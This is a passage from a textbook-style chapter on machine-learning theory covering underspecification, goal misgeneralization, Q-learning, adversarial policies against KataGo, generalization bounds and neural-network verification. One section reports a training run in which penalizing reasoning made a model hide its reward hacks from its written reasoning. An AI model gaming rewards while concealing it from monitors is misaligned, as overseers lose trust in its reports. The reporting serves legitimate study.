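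St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that the usual contrast between "lazy" training and feature learning is too simple. They found that although each unit's activation barely changes in a wide network, the combined size of the changes does not vanish. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since the squares of $m$ changes of size $1/\sqrt m$ add up to about 1. But the squares of the activations add up to about $m$, so the change relative to the activations still vanishes as the network widens.

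Their defense of the kernel as a baseline is more persuasive. They cite experiments in which kernel methods often outperformed ordinary fully connected networks of finite width, although standard convolutional networks, which are designed for images, usually did better than the kernels. They also show that if depth goes to infinity after width, the kernel's predictions on new inputs stop depending on the data, but the predictions remain informative if depth and training time grow at suitable rates as the dataset grows.

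Some convergence theorems cover training that changes the features, but they have their own restrictions. Mean-field theories describe an infinitely wide layer by the distribution of its units' weights and track how that distribution changes during training. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, these theories give convergence to the best possible distribution under specific conditions, including a single hidden layer. A theorem about such a limit can be true even if the limit explains real networks poorly.

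### Underspecification in trained networks

The line $w_1+w_2=2$ has a counterpart in large networks. Huang and Deng describe a proof that, for sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, all the lowest points of the training loss belong to one connected region. Many of these points represent the same function with its units rearranged or rescaled, so the size of the region does not by itself establish that trained networks behave differently, and we need experiments to show that.

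D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation across networks of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A developer using standard tests would have had no reason to prefer one of these networks to another, although some handled pixelation noticeably better.

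The differences can be much larger. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen made 100 copies of the language model BERT and trained each to judge whether one sentence implies another. On new examples from the training distribution, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested pairs in which the subject and object are swapped, such as "the nurse called the surgeon" and "the surgeon called the nurse", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

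More recent work suggests that chance does not always matter so much. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed a very similar course in all but a few runs. This is compatible with the BERT result, since runs can perform similarly on broad measures and still differ on a construction that the training data rarely tests.

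A hospital could use this method by asking a developer for several networks trained with different seeds and comparing their predictions on its own patients. Disagreement would show that the archive did not determine the answer. The hospital would learn less from agreement, because all the networks might have learned the same shortcut, such as the source hospital in the pneumonia study.

### Goal misgeneralization

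In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but reliably brings about something other than what its designers rewarded.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and monsters skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

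In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

The reward was correct in both games, and a convergence theorem for the training algorithm would not have prevented either failure. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward, just as the two linear models had the same loss.

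*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into theorems about training objectives. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end gives up at most about 1% of the available reward, so training that gets within 1% of the best average could still produce it. Training can instead minimize worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible policy on any single level, so that a level where the agent misses the coin counts in full however rare it is. The paper proves that approximately optimizing the average permits goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimizing worst-case regret does not.

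In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard approach, although they did not always find the policy the theorem describes. The theorem also assumes that some training levels distinguish the two goals, which requires a designer to have thought of the difference, at least in general terms.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Even on the training tasks, a language model's training loss may differ from what its developers care about. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run that penalized reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run accidentally applied this penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers.

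A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

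If those characteristics are a good measure of how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

The evidence that the penalty caused the change is fairly good. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as frequent throughout. But this was one small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Google presented the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

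### Q-learning and its table

Reinforcement learning has convergence theorems of its own, and the best known concerns Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

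Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, according to fixed probabilities.
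- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

The proof works because an exact update shrinks the largest error in the table to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, and the decreasing step sizes average out the randomness.

Go has about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, so no agent can visit each one even once. Practical systems replace the table of values with a neural network, which estimates values for positions it has never seen. The convergence guarantee then no longer applies, because updating the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for others.

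John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a simple example in which training diverges. A single weight $w$ estimates the value of one state as $w$ and of the next state as $2w$. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. If we update only on moves from the first state to the second, each update multiplies $w$ by $1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this factor is 1.08, so after 100 updates the error is about 2,200 times its starting size.

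### Self-play and the Go programs

Many game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the natural aim is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can benefit by switching alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against every opponent.

Self-play reaches an equilibrium only under certain conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version of a program learns only to beat the last one, the program will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that a different method works for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Each player repeatedly makes the best response to the opponent's whole record of past play. The moves may keep cycling, but their frequencies over the whole history converge to an equilibrium.

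In some games, people can calculate how close a trained strategy is to equilibrium. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, used a related form of self-play for a two-player version of poker. They calculated that a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game against the resulting strategy. This is much more useful than a theorem about the limit, because it applies to the strategy they actually had.

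Nobody can do that calculation for Go. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mostly by self-play and plays far better than human professionals. It relies on a neural network trained on recent games, so Robinson's theorem does not apply to it. If it had reached an equilibrium anyway, it would win every game with whichever color perfect play favors, so it would win at least half its games against anyone if it alternated colors.

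In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat it. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, an amateur, learned the method and, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program.

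KataGo beats strong humans and the adversary beats KataGo, but ordinary humans beat the adversary. Years of self-play had made KataGo very good against the kinds of opponents that self-play produces, and its record against professionals did not reveal its weakness to the adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair it in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They tested a version of KataGo trained on hand-constructed examples of the attack, another trained over repeated rounds against new adversaries, and a third built on a different type of network. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but freshly trained adversaries still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three programs, respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on surrounding a ring of stones. The repeated rounds somewhat resemble Robinson's scheme, but each trained only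 an approximate response and there were only a few of them, so we can't tell from her theorem how many more rounds the program would need.

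## Generalization bounds: from training data to new data

Generalization bounds limit how much higher a model's error can be on new cases than on its training examples, assuming both are drawn independently from the same distribution. Most of the bounds below concern the error rate, the fraction of cases a model gets wrong.

### From one model to a class of models

Suppose a hospital fixes a model $h$ before looking at any data, then counts its errors on $m$ examples. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error rate that the hospital observes and $R(h)$ the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

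$$P\big(|R(h)-\hat R(h)|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, the observed rate is within 2 percentage points of the true one with probability above 99.9%.

We can't apply this directly to training error, because training uses the examples to choose the model. If 1,000 models guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. A developer who picked that model would observe an error rate of 0%, but the model's true error rate is 50%.

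To allow for the choice, suppose that training picks from a finite class $H$ of $|H|$ models. The chance that at least one of them has a gap above $t$ is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most $2|H|e^{-2mt^2}$. If we set this equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$|R(h)-\hat R(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

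Since the bound holds for all the models at once, it holds for whichever one training produces. This property is called uniform convergence. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so doubling that number adds only 0.69 to the numerator.

### VC dimension

If the weights can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and the formula as it stands gives no useful bound. But an infinite class can produce only finitely many patterns of answers on $m$ examples. For example, if each model answers yes when a single measurement exceeds its threshold, there are infinitely many possible models, but they produce only $m+1$ patterns on $m$ different measurements.

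The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. It is 1 for the threshold models and 3 for a single unit with two inputs. Such a unit can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it can't label any four points in all sixteen. For example, it can't produce the exclusive or pattern.

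If the VC dimension is $d$, the number of patterns on $m\ge d$ examples is at most $(em/d)^d$. The quantity $d\ln(em/d)$ then replaces $\ln|H|$ in the bound, with slightly different constants. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) reviews the evidence that this is close to the best possible bound of its kind. For any method that picks a model from the class, some distribution makes its expected error exceed the lowest error in the class by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, doing better requires an assumption about the data.

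For ReLU networks, the VC dimension can be roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, so a network with a million weights and ten layers could have a VC dimension of around ten million. A bound based on that dimension is too loose to be useful with only 50,000 training examples.

### One formula, three results

The finite formula illustrates the problem for a network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits. There are $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ such networks, so $\ln|H|$ is about 11.1 million. With $\delta=0.05$ and 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful. The developer would need more than 5.5 million examples to bring it below 1.

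Now suppose the trained network can be written in 5,000 bits, using a code chosen before the data was seen. At most $2^{5000}$ networks have that length, so the bound falls to about 0.19. If the network's training error is 2%, its true error is at most about 21%.

Finally, suppose the developer tests the finished network on 10,000 fresh examples. The class now contains one model, and the bound is about 0.014. This bound doesn't depend on how many weights the network has, how the developer trained it, or whether it is a neural network.

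The plain test therefore gives a much stronger assurance, but it does not explain why the network succeeds. Although weaker, the compression bound provides part of an explanation, because a network that fits in 5,000 bits is too small to memorize 50,000 answers.

Developers often test many candidates on the same held-out examples. If they fix 1,000 candidates in advance and choose the best, the formula gives 0.023 instead of 0.014, a small increase. But the calculation no longer applies if they keep revising the model in response to its test scores, because then they haven't fixed the candidates in advance.

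### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) how badly the older bounds fitted deep learning. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings.

One network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images with both the true labels and the random ones. On new images, it scored about 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Standard techniques for discouraging memorization improved test accuracy somewhat, but networks generalized fairly well without them, and several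 could still fit random labels when these techniques were used.

This rules out explanations based on any bound that holds for every distribution and depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error. Those three were the same in both runs, so the bound must be the same too. It has to allow for an error rate of 90%, the true rate in the random-label run, so it can't explain the 14% error rate in the other run.

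The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) similarly points out that a convergence proof may provide no information about generalization. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines a philosophical question that the experiment also sharpened, which is whether simplicity explains the success of networks that fit their training data perfectly.

Many theorists responded with bounds based on the size of the trained weights instead of their number. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. As the number of training examples $m$ grew, test error fell in proportion to $1/m^{0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but make the bounds almost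 five times larger. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches, so these rates do not apply to every training setup.

They also proved that in some settings no refinement of uniform convergence can work. One of their examples is a linear classifier whose inputs combine a useful signal with many coordinates of random noise. Training leaves a trace of each example's noise in the weights. The noise in new examples is unrelated to these traces and mostly cancels out, so the classifier is accurate on them.

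Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a sample that is just as likely as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every classifier that training might produce, including one trained on the reversed sample. That classifier has a tiny true error but a 100% error on the original sample, so the bound must be close to 1. This remains true even if we exclude every classifier with a high true error. However, the theorem covers only particular constructions, and Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training that explicitly penalizes large weights.

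Bounds based on the size of the weights can still be far too loose to be useful. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a recent one for a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an upper limit of $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent on its error rate.

### How some bounds became useful

The finite formula divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among all the models. We can instead choose a prior $P$ before seeing the data and give each model $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ then replaces $\ln|H|$, so models we favored in advance get tighter bounds. A compression bound is a special case in which models with shorter descriptions get higher prior probability.

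PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a distribution $Q$ over models, which training may choose after seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average true error under every $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. If many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, $Q$ can spread over all of them, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ much smaller than if $Q$ specified every weight precisely.

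Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two classes, then searched for a broad distribution $Q$ over weights around the trained ones. They obtained error bounds of 16% to 22% for networks with far more weights than training examples, while bounds from held-out data were around 3%. Their results cover a randomized network that draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction, not the original trained network.

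Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2023) extended compression bounds to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained only a small set of adjustable numbers, so that a short code could describe the result, and bounded the average number of bits the model uses to encode each token of text. The guarantee applies to the compressed model, which performs substantially worse than an ordinary one.

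Bazinet and colleagues used the same compression method on CIFAR-10 and got an error bound of 20.2% for a network whose test error was 15.0%. This is less impressive than it looks, because they had first trained the network in the usual way on half of the data. They then used the other half to train an adjustment that fits in about 0.03 kilobytes. The penalty in the bound depends only on this adjustment, which improved the network slightly or not at all, so the second half of the data served mainly to test what the network had learned from the first.

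A similar division makes bounds possible for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a "teacher" version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher, letting the student differ from the base model only by a tiny, coarsely rounded update. Judging from the penalties they report, the update must have been around a kilobyte for most tasks.

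The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 440,000 to 2.5 million problems each. The bounds are lower limits on the student's accuracy and hold with 95% probability. They were 9% to 51% above the base model's accuracy and 6% to 11% below the student's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the bounds do not apply to the teacher.

The theorem assumes that the base model was fixed before the problems were drawn. Zhu and colleagues used public collections of problems, some years older than Qwen3.5. If the base model had already learned some of the answers from its training data, this assumption would be false, and the bound could overstate how well the student does on really new problems.

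Other researchers have tried to find a bound that applies to the original model without changing it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound is the sum of four terms: the model's loss when it runs on the rewritten activity, the difference between that loss and the original model's loss, an allowance for text that needs unexpected features, and a penalty for the number of possible sets of features.

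The loss is in bits per token, smoothed so that one very surprising token can't make it infinite. For GPT-2 Small the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and for Gemma-2B it is 13.60, compared with 17.97. The measured losses were about 7.4 and 6.4 bits, so each bound is more than 7 bits above the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a plain test bound would be tighter. With their 70,000 test sequences, it would be less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss.

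They argue that their bound is useful because it links generalization to sparse internal features, but their results give little support for this. For GPT-2 Small, the set of features in use was hardly sparse, containing 24,399 of the 24,576 in the dictionary. Their penalty relies on a crude estimate of how many such sets exist. Counting the ways to leave out 177 features instead would lower the bound to about 9.3 bits. If the set contained the whole dictionary, only one set would be possible, so there would be almost no penalty and the result would be nearly a plain test bound.

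Bazinet and colleagues have a more general way to bound the original model's error. If a model $f$ gets a case wrong, then either a simpler model $h$ also gets it wrong or the two disagree. The error of $f$ is therefore at most the error of $h$ plus the rate of disagreement, which one can estimate without labels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a test error of 5.8%. The bound was 35% with a compressed $h$ and 28% with a PAC-Bayes one. It was tightest, at 17%, when they trained $h$ on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. Testing the original classifier on 10,000 labeled images would give a bound of about 6.4% at the same confidence.

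### What an average hides

A held-out test also has limits. A model with a true failure rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$ chance of completing 10,000 independent tests without a failure, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. In general, zero failures in $n$ tests give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The calculation is the same as for the mammogram certificate when there are no cancers among the dismissed cases and the confidence level is 95%.

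For a service with a million uses a day, a bound of 3 in 10,000 allows 300 failures a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one a day. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate in use is the same as in testing, which might not be true of a model that could fail selectively.

The bound is weaker still for small groups. If 1% of the test cases come from patients with a rare condition, that is only 100 cases, and a model that fails on none of them could still have a failure rate of 3% in that group. As the pneumonia study showed, a test also guarantees nothing about hospitals it didn't include.

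Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A hospital can build such sets around any model:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives to that answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer on 999 labeled cases that played no part in training.
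3. Take the 900th smallest of these scores as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the score of the correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds for any sample size, provided the cutoff is adjusted to match. It holds even for a useless model, although such a model will produce long lists.

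But the 90% is an average over patients. Coverage could be 100% for four fifths of them and 50% for the rest. A doctor looking at one patient's list could not tell from the guarantee which group that patient is in.

This has no general fix. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at each individual value of a continuous input, for every distribution, and still be informative. If the outcome is a number, a method with that guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite average length. This is because no finite sample contains enough patients exactly like this one to rule out that they behave differently from patients with similar inputs.

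Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) studied a weaker requirement in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*. Suppose we want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. Covering 98% of people overall is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can do essentially better than this. For groups named in advance, such as women with dense breasts, hospitals can get 90% coverage without raising overall coverage to 98% by finding a separate cutoff for each group, if they have enough labeled cases from every group.

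### What training bounds are good for

Bounds based on training error are worth studying even though plain tests do well, partly because they guide the design of learning methods. Bartlett and colleagues describe methods that minimize the sum of the training error and a penalty for complexity. If the penalty is a valid uniform bound, such a method automatically finds a near-optimal compromise between fitting the data and keeping the model simple. Support vector machines, among the most successful classifiers before deep learning, make this kind of trade-off.

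The approach may also help with language models. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech. The prior was each prompt's probability under a language model, so the bound favored short, natural wording. Optimizing for training accuracy produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. Optimizing the bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%). The bound itself was 46.8%, too weak to be a useful assurance. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

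Bounds can also indicate when the training error is trustworthy. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories typically takes at least 166,000 bits to describe, so its compression bound is above 1 even though its training error is zero. A network that also has zero training error but fits in 5,000 bits has a bound of 0.19. The compression bound therefore distinguishes the two networks, unlike the bounds that the random-label experiment ruled out.

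When labeled data are scarce, a training bound can be about as tight as a bound from a held-out test. Suppose a hospital has 500 labeled cases of a rare disease. If it holds out 100 of them, a test will determine the error rate to within 0.136. If it instead uses all 500 to choose among 1,000 simple scoring rules fixed in advance, the finite formula gives a margin of 0.103. Holding out half the cases would narrow the test's margin to 0.086 but leave only 250 for choosing the rule.

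## Verifying a trained network: proofs about every input in a region

A generalization bound allows some failures without saying where they are. Verification tries to rule out failures altogether, but only within a chosen region. A verifier is a program that takes one trained network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $P$ of acceptable outputs, and tries to settle whether

$$f(x)\in P\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

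Often $X$ contains an image and all images close to it, and $P$ contains every output that gives the original label. Together, $X$ and $P$ form the specification, which someone has to write.

The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". When it returns "false", it normally supplies a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" if it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it isn't sound, because it may miss the counterexamples to a false property.

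### Bounding and splitting

The simplest sound method is to compute an interval for each unit in turn. Take the small network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1]$$

and suppose we want to prove that $y\le1.5$. Each of the two units has an output between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails, although $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The interval calculation allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

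Splitting the region at $x=0$ solves this. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0 and $y$ lies in $[0,1]$. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0 and $y$ again lies in $[0,1]$. Both halves satisfy $y\le1.5$, so the whole region does.

Linear relaxation is a way to keep track of the shared input without splitting. If a unit's input $z$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line joining its endpoints and above any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

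$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to exactly 1, which proves $y\le1$ in one step.

Relaxation can still give too loose a bound. The tent function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ has a maximum of 1 on $[-1,1]$, but the best upper bound from these lines is 1.5, with $\alpha=\tfrac14$ for the second unit. If we split at $x=0$, the function is 0 on the left half, and the lines give a bound of exactly 1 on the right half. One split is enough, even though the second unit can still be either on or off. Modern verifiers combine relaxation and splitting in a method called branch and bound. They relax, split a unit if the bound is too weak, and repeat on each part until they prove every part or find a counterexample.

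In the worst case, each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Thirty such units give about a billion cases, and 300 give about $2\times10^{90}$. Good bounds eliminate many cases early, but there is reason to doubt that any method can always avoid the explosion, because logical formulas can be rewritten as networks. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only when $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ equals 1 in that case and 0 for the other true-or-false assignments. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and positive in between. If we add one such term for every clause and every variable, the total can reach 0 only if some assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that could always decide in polynomial time whether the total stays positive would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible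 unless P equals NP.

One can instead look for a different network that is easier to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes theorems that extend universal approximation to show that any given network has another close to it for which simple interval bounds work well. As with the original theorem, knowing that such a network exists is not much help in practice, because the construction is probably exponential in size.

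### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, used to solve systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLU units. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them violate the ReLU relation, and repairs violations as it goes. It splits a unit into cases only when repeated repairs fail.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units and only five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. One property they checked was that the network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days, and others never finished.

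Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The competition has also grown. The previous year's edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

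| Problem set | Weights per network | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |

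The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators are much larger than the photograph classifiers, but only five of their inputs vary, so a verifier can cover the region by cutting it into small boxes. The overall success rate of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, while the CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a basic relaxation could handle.

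Splitting made a large difference on some sets. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, but it proved 120 of 121 on a set of malware classifiers, where splitting was almost unnecessary.

Vibecheck, which placed second, settled 3,108 problems and received no penalties for incorrect results. Its makers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

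Developers often make networks easier to verify by including the bounds in the training objective, but this usually lowers accuracy. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel value classified 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could also prove for 66.0% of test images that no such change would alter the correct answer. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for these specially trained networks, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts took more than 1,000 seconds.

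Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result counted as incorrect. Incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and 955 of them came from a single tool whose author found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The total therefore greatly exaggerates how often the tools "proved" something false. But a false proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some may have gone unnoticed.

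To catch more of them, the competition includes networks with known answers. Some encode logical formulas as described above, and others contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organizers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Bounds usually get looser as they pass through more layers, which makes large networks hard to verify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed a method that avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often.

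The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If $f$ returns the winning label with probability $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ returns the same label for every input within Euclidean distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33.

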